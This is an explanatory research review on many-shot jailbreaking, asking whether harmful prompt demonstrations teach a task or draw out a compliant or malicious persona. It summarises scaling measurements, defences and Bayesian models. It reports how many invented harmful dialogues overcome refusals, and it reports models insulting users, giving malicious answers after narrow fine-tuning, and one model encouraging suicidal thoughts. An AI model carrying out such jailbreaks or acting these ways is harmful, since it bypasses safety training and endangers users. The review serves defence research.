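# Whether harmful demonstrations teach a language model a task or bring out a compliant persona

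## The two readings and what each predicts

Many-shot jailbreaking is a way to get a safety-trained language model to answer harmful requests by filling its prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers such requests. It became practical during 2023, when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from roughly the length of a long essay to that of several novels. The method has worked on models from several developers. Researchers are less sure whether the model learns a specific pattern from the dialogues, as it learns any task from a prompt, or takes on a different character.

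The standard case comes from Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the company's own research. A user asks for dangerous instructions and the model declines. The user then repeats the question, this time after a made-up conversation in which an assistant happily answers a dangerous request. With one or a handful of such dialogues, the model will probably still decline. With a very large number, up to 256 in Anthropic's tests, it answers. In the technical paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) report that five dialogues did not work on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, for requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated content, while 256 worked consistently. The model's weights did not change between the refusal and the answer. Newer models vary a good deal. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From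 Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) put up to 128 examples in front of harmful questions, and one of their four models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, kept refusing almost throughout.

### Basic terms

Developers build a chat model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then adjusts it on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the responses the developer wants more likely. One part of post-training, refusal training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers sometimes omit this part for research, which produces a "helpful-only" model that follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse. Anil and colleagues used one to write their dialogues.

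In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example, in which the prompt contains sentences about finance labelled "positive", "neutral" and "negative", but the labels have swapped meanings that the model has to work out from the examples. Each worked question-and-answer example is called a demonstration, or shot, and a demonstration is harmful if the assistant gives a harmful answer in it. Compliance means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it.

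Harmful demonstrations differ in whether the user asked for the harm. In the usual jailbreak, the user requests something harmful and the assistant complies. In other experiments, the user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues used insults, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used risky advice on money and extreme sports. An assistant that is merely compliant might give dangerous instructions to a user who wanted them, but it would have no reason to insult a user who asked an ordinary question.

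A persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can simulate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the observation that predicting text well means predicting people. To continue a story about a man asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, a model must in some way represent what he wants. On their account, pre-training leaves a model with a large repertoire of characters, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful and harmless Assistant. The Assistant persona is not perfectly stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, drifted away from it while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

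Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows from narrow harmful training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their original finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after further training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to code. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) applies a strict test that counts a response only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the domain of the training data. The domain condition is needed because a model trained on risky financial advice will probably give a risky answer to somebody who wants to make money quickly, which shows only that the training worked. In-context emergent misalignment is the same effect produced by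 examples in the prompt instead of by training.

### The two readings

Suppose a prompt contains a run of demonstrations, each pairing a request *x* with an answer *y*, and ends with a new request.

On the task reading, the demonstrations teach a specific mapping from inputs to outputs, which the model learns just as it learns the swapped finance labels. The model applies the mapping to new requests that fall under it and otherwise behaves as it would without the demonstrations.

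On the persona reading, the demonstrations are evidence about who is speaking. The model shifts towards a character who would plausibly have given those answers, and that character then answers any later question, including ones unlike anything in the prompt.

Anil and colleagues lean towards the task reading, or at least towards the mechanisms it proposes. They hypothesise that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share mechanisms, partly because success in both follows a similar power law as the number of examples grows. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* comes close to stating the persona reading directly, describing models as acting on personas consistent with the behaviour in their context. Marks and colleagues offer a useful test question for this reading: "What sort of character would say y in response to x?"

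They ask that question mainly about training examples, and applying it to prompts is an extra step, though one with some support. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of internal activity that control a model's character traits, and Marks and colleagues note that examples of a trait in the prompt can strengthen these patterns, just as training data can. They also say they don't know how fully personas explain model behaviour.

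Under the persona reading, it also matters whether the harm in the demonstrations was requested. Marks and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, which trains a model on the same insecure code but rewrites the user's message to ask for it, and the broad misalignment then goes away. Their explanation is that writing insecure code on request is ordinary instruction-following, while inserting it unasked suggests malice. If prompts work like training here, the persona reading predicts that the standard jailbreak brings out a compliant character, while demonstrations of gratuitous insults or reckless advice bring out a nasty one. Results from one kind of demonstration therefore may not carry over to the other.

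### Three things a model could learn

The task reading leaves open how wide the mapping is. Given a prompt full of dialogues in which an assistant helps with deception, a model could learn the narrow rule of answering questions about deception, or the general rule of answering everything. Or it could take on a character who helps with deception. This character might be merely compliant, never refusing a request, or malicious and glad of the harm.

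Both readings can explain a model that learns the general rule "answer every question." The rule is a task, since it specifies inputs and outputs without mentioning personality, but it also describes fairly completely how a compliant persona behaves. If demonstrations about deception lead a model to answer questions about violence, a defender of the task reading can say the model learned a broad task, and a defender of the persona reading can say the demonstrations brought out a broadly compliant persona. Spread to other harmful topics is therefore evidence against a narrow mapping, but it doesn't help decide between a broad task and a compliant persona.

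Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query. On 44 prompts meant to draw out malicious or unethical answers, it scored 7% for misalignment, and its failures were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After further training on bad advice, the model became broadly misaligned. Answering every query and being malicious are therefore separate conditions, at least in this model. However, training produced both conditions, and a prompt full of examples might produce them together.

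A model can also take on a character without behaving harmfully. When Kim, Berczi and Ududec induced personas in models using only biographical facts, the models fully adopted the harmless personas with almost no misalignment. Evidence that a model has changed character therefore does not establish that it has turned malicious.

### Scope and machinery

Whether a model learns a mapping, a rule or a character is a question about scope, meaning how far the effect extends beyond the demonstrations. How the learning happens inside the model is a separate question. Many papers on jailbreaking study this internal mechanism, and it is easy to assume that their results also settle the question of scope.

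Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, treat many-shot jailbreaking as implicit fine-tuning. In their analysis, reading harmful demonstrations shifts a model's internal state approximately as a small round of training on the same examples would. This seems to fit the task reading, but it could also fit the persona reading, because emergent misalignment came from actual fine-tuning on narrow data, and implicit fine-tuning could bring out a persona in the same way.

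*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) starts from a rival view of the mechanism, in which in-context learning is inference over latent behaviours and does not update parameters. This view also leaves open whether the model infers a task or a persona. In Bayesian accounts of this kind, latent concepts are hypotheses about what is generating the text, and such a hypothesis could be about a task or a person.

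Work by Bigelow and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell the two readings apart. They apply one Bayesian account both to the swapped finance labels and to five persona datasets, including psychopathy and narcissism. In the persona datasets, a model reads a statement and answers Yes or No to whether it would say it. The persona's answer is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half, so a model that always says Yes gets only half of them right. A model that answers correctly after a hundred demonstrations may have taken on a psychopathic character, or it may have learned to sort statements into callous and decent ones and answer Yes to the callous ones, which is a labelling task no stranger than the finance one. The account treats both possibilities as growing belief in a target concept, so a good fit doesn't show which one happened.

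Bayesian accounts do help explain when a broad hypothesis should beat a narrow one. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* contrasts broad concepts, such as an entire persona, with narrow patches, such as answering one particular question differently. Varied evidence favours the broad concept because one hypothesis covers all of it, while the narrow alternative needs a patch for each item. If that is right, demonstrations on one topic could teach the same model something different from demonstrations on twenty, and there may be no single answer to what harmful demonstrations teach.

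### What each candidate predicts

Most of the predictions below follow from the definitions, but two rows need some background. The row on harmless examples concerns demonstrations in which a user asks something innocent and the assistant helps. Dai and Patel proposed three hypotheses about these, in which compliance depends on all demonstrations, only the harmful ones, or some combination of the two. The row on internal features concerns directions, which are patterns across the numbers a model computes as it reads. Each direction corresponds to some property of the text or of the coming answer. Earlier studies that Dai and Patel summarise found that removing a direction for refusal suppresses refusals, and that models often compress demonstrations into a "task vector" that represents the task. A persona feature is a direction that is active when the model represents a particular kind of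 character, such as the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

| | Narrow mapping: "answer questions of this kind" | General rule: "answer everything" | Compliant character | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other harmful topics | Refusals continue, unless the demonstrations already span many topics | Refusals fall on every topic | Refusals fall on every topic | Refusals fall on every topic |
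| Harmless questions | No change beyond copied style | No change, since the model already answered them | More eager or flattering tone, sound content | Hostile, reckless or unethical answers |
| Adding harmless examples | Little effect | More compliance if the rule is "the assistant answers"; no effect if it is "answer even harmful requests" | Unclear, since a helpful answer fits this character and the default Assistant equally well | Less compliance, since good answers to ordinary questions point back to the default Assistant |
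| Dependence on format | Strong where the layout is part of the pattern | Weak | Weak for layout, strong for whether the harmful text appears as the assistant's own conduct | Same as for the compliant character |
| Internal features | A task vector for the topic; the refusal direction weakens on that topic only | The refusal direction weakens on all harmful requests; persona features stay put | Movement away from the default Assistant towards obliging traits, on harmless questions too | Features for malicious characters become active, on harmless questions too |

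The row on harmless questions is the best test for malice, because only the malicious character would be expected to answer them badly. The test works only if the questions really lie outside the demonstrated topic, which is the quick-money problem again. The columns for the general rule and the compliant character differ mostly in tone and in what happens inside the model, so there may be little behavioural difference to find.

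The format row covers Liu and colleagues' comparison of harmful answers presented as an assistant's past replies with the same answers presented as documents to consult. Both readings predict a gap between the two, so a gap alone does not favor the persona reading. The task reading predicts one because a quoted document is not a worked example. Liu and colleagues say that plain instruction-following would account for part of their pattern, and that their data identify a condition for the effect but do not establish a single internal mechanism.

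Adding harmless examples can push the harmful ones further from the final question, so a drop in compliance might come from position rather than character. The result in any row could also be mixed, because under the Bayesian accounts a model can put weight on several hypotheses at once. It might then comply on every harmful topic but give strange answers to only a few of the harmless questions.

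If jailbreaks use the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to block them without also damaging the learning from examples that users rely on, as Anil and colleagues warn. If harmful demonstrations instead work mainly by moving a model off its default character, developers could try to keep that character stable without interfering with task learning.

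## How compliance grows with the number of examples

In April 2024, Anil and colleagues published the measurements that later work on many-shot jailbreaking starts from. They put increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations into the prompt and recorded how Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B responded. These models date from 2023, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current models. The shape of the growth in compliance has held up better, and it is the main evidence that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanism as harmless ones.

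### The rise from 5 examples to 256

The experiments covered three settings. The first used malicious user requests in four categories, written by a helpful-only model. The second used yes/no questions that probe for psychopathy, narcissism and similar traits, and the harmful answer was the one a person with the trait would give. The third used 568 harmless questions, which the assistant in the demonstrations answered with insults.

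Claude 2.0 also classified the responses to the malicious requests as refusals or harmful answers. Its prompt included about a dozen labelled examples, and its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses in each category that were harmful.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
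| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The paper leads with a contrast between 5 examples and 256, but compliance rises gradually between them. The detailed figures for malicious requests stop at 205 examples, where Claude 2.0 still refused about three in five violent or hateful requests. Compliance was still rising in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

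Compliance rose faster in the other two settings. The rate of insulting responses passed 50% after about 8 demonstrations and 90% after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held more than about 128 examples.

It is a little surprising that insults appeared after far fewer examples than dangerous instructions did, since swearing at a user who asked an innocent question seems further from the default Assistant than answering a question it should have declined. Either reading can explain this. If the demonstrations teach a task, insults are easy to learn because they are short and uniform. If they bring out a persona, an insult is strong evidence about its character. Safety training may also have covered dangerous requests more heavily.

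A separate part of the team repeated the main experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. The best method HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model reached 2%.

### The power law

Counting harmful answers gives little information when the count is nearly always zero. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, written in advance. That probability can rise a thousandfold while the model still refuses every time. Its growth followed a simple formula:

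−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C·n^(−α) + K

On the left, P is the probability the model gives to the prewritten harmful answer to the final question, and E is the average over many such questions. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes it positive. The whole quantity, called the negative log-likelihood, falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely.

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and safety training is meant to make C large. The exponent α sets how quickly further examples reduce that resistance. K is a floor that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

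When K is zero, the graph is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. C determines the line's height, so the paper calls it the intercept, and α, the slope, determines its steepness.

Suppose α is 0.5 and K is 0, so the negative log-likelihood is C divided by the square root of n. Suppose also that a jailbreak counts as successful when this value falls to 2, a probability of about 14%. If C is 16, the attack needs 64 examples. If better safety training doubles C to 32, the attack needs 256, four times as many.

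Doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by 2^(1/α), so the same training has a much larger effect when the slope is shallower. With α at 0.25, doubling C would multiply the number by 16. If α were 0, extra examples would have no effect. A floor K above 2 would also stop the attack at any length. But a defence that only raises C eventually fails if the prompt can be long enough.

In the two settings with free-text answers, the measure depends on wording as well as on willingness to comply, because it uses the probability of every word in the prewritten answer. A helpful-only model wrote both the demonstrated answers and the test answers, so a model that copies the demonstrated style will assign the test answer a higher probability even if it has become no more willing to give it. Imitation of style could therefore explain part of the fall in those curves. The yes/no questions avoid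 this problem, and the counts of harmful answers show that compliance did rise.

### The case for shared machinery

Anil and colleagues ran the same measurement on six harmless question sets, including LogiQA (logical reasoning), TriviaQA (general knowledge), and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The probability of the right answer followed a power law on all six. They based their hypothesis of a shared mechanism on this similarity.

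The harmless and harmful tests are only loosely comparable, because the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, before any post-training, while the harmful tests used models with safety training. The curves have the same form, but the paper does not argue that harmful and harmless tasks share the same exponent.

A simple mechanism can also produce a power law. Anil and colleagues work through a toy model in which one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, averages what it finds across all the demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations, n, grows, the average settles down, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The calculation doesn't depend on what the demonstrations contain. They left the question of whether real models do this to later work.

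Across Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, larger ones had larger exponents, which fits the general finding that larger models learn better from examples. In the insult setting, swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" moved the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged, so further examples had about the same effect as before.

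The result on model size depends on the formula. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues fit a different law to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its exponent is the same at every size, and a larger model only has a lower floor. The law fits TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not the psychopathy questions. Size may affect harmful and harmless learning differently, which would count slightly against a single mechanism. The poor fit may also be an accident of a formula with six adjustable parameters.

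### What safety training moved

If harmful answers come from ordinary learning, training a model to refuse might leave that learning intact. Anil and colleagues tested this by refitting the power law at several points during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good responses directly, and reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a second model scores highly. Both methods raised the intercept, so the harmful answer started out less likely, but neither reduced the slope.

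They then used supervised learning to train the model to give a harmless final answer to prompts with up to ten demonstrations, harmful and harmless in every combination. They tested it on prompts with up to 30 demonstrations. As training went on, the harmful answer became less likely when the prompt had few examples, but adding harmful examples still raised its probability at nearly the same rate. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model gave the same result, and the floor K did not change significantly in either experiment.

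After enough supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them. Harmful demonstrations remained effective after this training.

Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may be enough to stop the attack in a model with a short context window, since the window can hold only a limited number of examples. They also say that their results do not rule out a qualitatively different kind of training that would lower the slope.

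### A study in which the slope did fall

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported a different result with a much smaller model. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B greatly flattened the relationship between the number of examples and the chance of a harmful answer.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing a harmful request or politely answering a harmless one. Half of these attacks used invented labels in place of the model's real markers for user and assistant turns, because an operator can strip the real markers from a user's message and attackers may then make up their own. The other training examples were ordinary conversations, plus a few number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

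Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the answers at the largest number of demonstrations tested, 48 for most sets and 28 for the third. The table covers attacks that used the real markers. A negative slope means harmful answers still became more likely as the number of examples grew.

| Test set | Appropriate answers before training | Appropriate answers after training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
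| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 56% | 98% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source | 79% | 96% | +0.002 |
| Insults | 4% | 100% | +0.001 |

The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples. In a parity task, it saw strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by the matching string of "odd" and "even", and had to continue the pattern without instructions. It did as well as the original model with anything from 1 to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but judges preferred the original model's style in long, ordinary conversations.

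The slope stayed clearly negative, however, on harmful requests from the same source as the training data, and Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples. That many examples would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what Llama 3.1 8B could read in their setup. For this test set, at least, they have postponed jailbreaks, much as a higher intercept would.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success mainly to the invented labels in the training data, and report that without them the model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so they measured how well the defence generalised to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful requests or 65 insults and never tested beyond 48, so their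 flat slopes fall within the range of lengths used in training. They argue that training on longer attacks could extend the protection, which would need testing at several hundred examples.

The parity result shows that blocking many-shot jailbreaks did not damage learning from examples in general in this one small model, despite the earlier warning that it might. This means one behaviour can be blocked without harming the other, but it doesn't show that they use different circuits. The model may have kept a single learning mechanism and also learned to recognise a run of harmful dialogues and refuse. On the persona reading, training may instead have made the Assistant character harder to dislodge. Ackerman and Panickssery describe a jailbroken model as responding as if it were the "fake" assistant in the prompt, which sounds like the persona reading, but their tests don't distinguish adopting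 a character from learning a task.

### Measurements on newer models

Harmful demonstrations still had a large effect on several 2026 models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports results for prompts with 0, 4, 8 and 12 harmful demonstrations. With text-based attacks, the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 11% with no demonstrations to 29% with four and 47% with twelve. The share rose from 19% to 51% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it rose similarly for five smaller open models from the Qwen and Kimi families.

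These figures are not comparable with those for Claude 2.0, which gave almost no harmful answers with 16 demonstrations. The researchers had also applied adversarial perturbations, small changes optimised to draw out harmful output, to both the demonstrations and the final questions. These perturbations probably explain much of the harm at zero examples. The list of prohibited content was also broad and included unauthorised legal, financial and medical advice. The experiment shows that examples add to an existing attack, but it does not cleanly measure their effect alone.

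In the Qwen family, the 30-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers than the 2-billion-parameter model at every number of examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 21% to 60%, while the smaller model's rose from 37% to 72%, so the examples had a slightly larger effect on the larger model (39 percentage points against 35).

Other 2026 work points to limits on the growth. In Dai and Patel's tests, 128 examples hardly changed GPT-OSS-20B's compliance. Chen and colleagues found that adding one fixed safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially reduces the success of attacks that use harmful examples. Refusals at the start had a smaller effect in tests by Anil and colleagues, where 20 of them reduced the success of a 205-example attack only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Compliance evidently depends on more than the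 number of harmful examples.

### What the curve leaves open

Several formulas describe the growth about equally well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted four of them to seven Llama and Gemma models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The data covered reasoning tests, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaks. One formula was the power law, and another assumed that a model updates its beliefs about the task as a Bayesian would. Average relative errors ran from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian account but that they have not proved it.

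The 2026 multimodal study used a different curve, the logistic, in which each added example multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor. Fitted on some prompt configurations, the curve predicted the success rate on others with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. A good fit to any of these curves is weak evidence for the mechanism that inspired it.

Compliance could follow the same curve if the model were inferring a character rather than learning a task. A prompt with only a few harmful replies is more likely to be an odd transcript of the usual Assistant than to come from another character. Each further reply makes the other character more likely, until the model answers as that character. The intercept would then reflect how strongly training favours the Assistant, and the slope how much each reply counts against it. Safety training that raised the intercept and left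 the slope unchanged would produce what Anil and colleagues saw. If the model were learning a task, the same training would have made the mapping from requests to harmful replies less likely at the outset without changing how fast the model learns it.

In the data of Anil and colleagues, answering trivia looks like a task, while giving a psychopath's answers to personality questions could reflect either a learned task or a persona. Both followed a power law, so finding a power law does not distinguish the two explanations.

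For most of these curves, Anil and colleagues drew the final question from the same set as the demonstrations. When the final question was on a different topic from the demonstrations, the result depended on how varied the demonstrations were. A curve that tracks only the demonstrated behaviour would look the same whether or not the rest of the model's behaviour changed.

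## Mathematical models of learning from harmful examples

Two lines of work derive the growth of compliance from an account of what happens as a model reads harmful examples. In the Bayesian account, the model infers what kind of source is producing the text. In the fine-tuning account, reading the examples changes the model much as a short round of training on them would. Neither account settles whether the model learns a task or takes on a persona, but the mathematics helps show why, and what researchers would have to measure instead.

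### Examples as evidence

Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. They suppose that a model weighs a target concept, such as a psychopathic character, against its complement, which covers every behaviour that does not fit the target. The odds of the target are its probability divided by the complement's, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after reading the prompt equal the log-odds beforehand, called the prior, plus a term for how much better the target predicts the examples than the complement does.

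For the evidence term, Bigelow and colleagues borrow an assumption from research on how people learn concepts: each answer that contradicts a concept lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. Every demonstration in their prompts fits the target and contradicts the complement, so the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. In real models, however, later examples add less than earlier ones, as the power law describes. They therefore multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α), giving γN^(1−α), where γ sets the strength of the evidence and α sets how quickly the contribution of extra examples shrinks. The discount comes from measured curves rather than Bayes' rule, so part of the observed shape is built into the equation.

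Activation steering supplies the last term. It adds a direction to the model's internal activations, multiplied by a strength m that the researcher chooses. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a concept rise in a straight line as the activations move along the matching direction. Steering then adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant, and adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains. For that reason they treat steering as a change to the prior. With b for the original prior, the whole model is:

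log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of the target behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The evidence is then the square root of N, so it takes 36 examples to cancel the prior. If steering adds 3 to the log-odds, 9 examples are enough.

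| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 27% |
| 9 | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 73% |
| 36 | 50% | 95% |
| 64 | 88% | 99% |

Steering in the opposite direction, with a contribution of −3, would raise the crossover to 81 examples. Safety training that lowered the prior from −6 to −12 would raise it to 144. As long as γ is positive and α is below 1, enough examples will always overcome the prior.

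### How well the equation fits

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five sets of a thousand yes/no questions each. The sets concern psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues put between 0 and 128 examples in the prompt and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They computed each steering direction as the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of answer and applied it at a single layer.

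For each persona, this produced 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, each taken over 100 random prompts. The equation has four adjustable parameters. Averaged over the five personas, its predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98, and its predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Correlations over the full range of settings were also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, although Qwen's crossover correlation was lower, at 0.91. The equation also fit the much larger Llama-3.1-70B well (0.98), which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

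These figures are a little less impressive than they look. The fitting left out blocks of neighbouring steering strengths but included every number of examples from 0 to 128. The test therefore shows that the equation can fill in the effect of a steering strength it was not fitted to. It does not show that measurements on short prompts predict behaviour on long ones, which a developer worried about many-shot jailbreaking would want to know. A high correlation is also fairly easy to get here, because the probabilities run from near 0 to a long plateau near 1, and any S-shaped curve that rises in the right place will match most of the points.

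Arora and colleagues tested whether results from short prompts could predict results from long ones, using their own Bayesian formula and small models they had trained on artificial text. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve, their formula predicted the rest with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. When they fitted the first 10%, the power law did slightly better.

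When steering is strong, the straight-line assumption no longer holds, and the models' answers drift towards an even split between Yes and No, even after long prompts. Steering had no clear effect in some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct. The equation is also more accurate for averages over many prompts than for individual prompts.

The most informative result for the dispute over tasks and personas comes from a dataset that involves no persona, a finance task with swapped labels. Bigelow and colleagues built a steering direction from the contrast between the normal and the swapped labels, fitted the same equation, and got a correlation of 0.96. The model needed many more examples to learn the swapped labels than to match the personas, but the learning curve had the same S shape and steering shifted it in the same way.

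The equation therefore works about as well when the target concept is a labelling rule as when it may be a character, so a good fit on the psychopathy questions does not favour either interpretation.

### Why the curve cannot separate task from persona

The equation allows only two possibilities, the target and everything else. Bigelow and colleagues list this restriction to binary concepts as a limitation, and it matters here because the dispute involves at least three possibilities: the default Assistant, a narrow task and a different character.

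Suppose a model initially gives the Assistant a probability of 98%, a narrow task ("answer requests like these") 1.5%, and a new character 0.5%. Suppose also that the task and the character predict each harmful demonstration equally well, and much better than the Assistant does. Each demonstration multiplies the odds of each against the Assistant by the same factor, so the ratio between the task and the character stays at three to one. After enough demonstrations, the Assistant has almost no probability left, while the task has about 75% and the character about 25%.

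The compliance curve in this example is identical to the curve for a single concept that started at 2%. A researcher who measured only compliance could fit it very accurately but could not tell the 75% from the 25%. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves their relative odds unchanged. To separate the two hypotheses, a researcher has to ask a question that the model would answer differently under each, or use demonstrations that one predicts better than the other.

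*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* presents a simpler version of the Bayesian account, in which an aligned model has a "safe" mode and a "harmful" mode. Each harmful example adds to the log-odds of the harmful mode and each refusal subtracts from them. This version does not discount evidence for length, but it applies a penalty when several harmful examples come from the same category, because they partly repeat each other.

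The paper also offers some evidence that two is the right number of modes. It fits statistical models with one to four clusters to internal states collected from Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts. A standard measure that rewards good fit and penalises complexity favoured two clusters, with a score of 96,813 against 100,323 for three and 100,988 for one (lower is better). But a model that refuses some requests and answers others would probably produce two clusters whether harmful demonstrations teach a task or bring out a persona. The second cluster might represent a persona, a task, or simply the state of being about to comply.

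One practical use of the two-mode model is to motivate refusals as a defence. However, adding eight harmless examples to every prompt lowered ordinary performance, with Qwen3-VL-30B's average benchmark score falling from 79.1 to 76.8. The researchers therefore trained a separate detector to estimate the risk of each input. The system adds the examples only when the estimate falls in an uncertain middle range. It leaves clearly harmless inputs unchanged and refuses clearly harmful ones.

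### What safety training changes

In a Bayesian account, safety training could work by making a harmful concept less likely at the start, or by making the model learn the concept more slowly from examples. Arora and colleagues designed their formula to separate these possibilities. Rearranged into log-odds, the core of it is:

log-odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K·n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated behaviour and of the alternative, and n is the number of examples. P⁺ is the probability of a demonstrated answer if the model is certain of the demonstrated behaviour, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternative. The efficiency K scales how much each example counts. The speed of learning depends jointly on K and the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻. As n grows, the probability of a demonstrated answer rises toward its maximum, P⁺.

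They first tried this on small models trained from scratch on sequences from five artificial random processes, all equally common. They then trained the models further on sequences from just one process, to imitate training that favours one behaviour. Small amounts of this training changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other four processes largely intact. Larger amounts also damaged that knowledge, and bigger models needed more training to suppress the other processes. A second training method, which rewards a model for preferring good responses to bad ones, lowered the probabilities for all five processes, including the favoured one.

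Arora and colleagues then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, both on harmful requests and on three sets of personality questions. With enough examples, the probability of the harmful concept still rose to nearly 1. They conclude that alignment reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour but does not affect how readily a model learns it from examples.

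The fitted values in the appendix are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. The table shows the efficiency K and the ceiling P⁺ for both versions. CREAK is a harmless set of true/false questions that test common sense.

| Question set | K, base | K, after post-training | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
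| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.5–0.6 | about 1.0 |
| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

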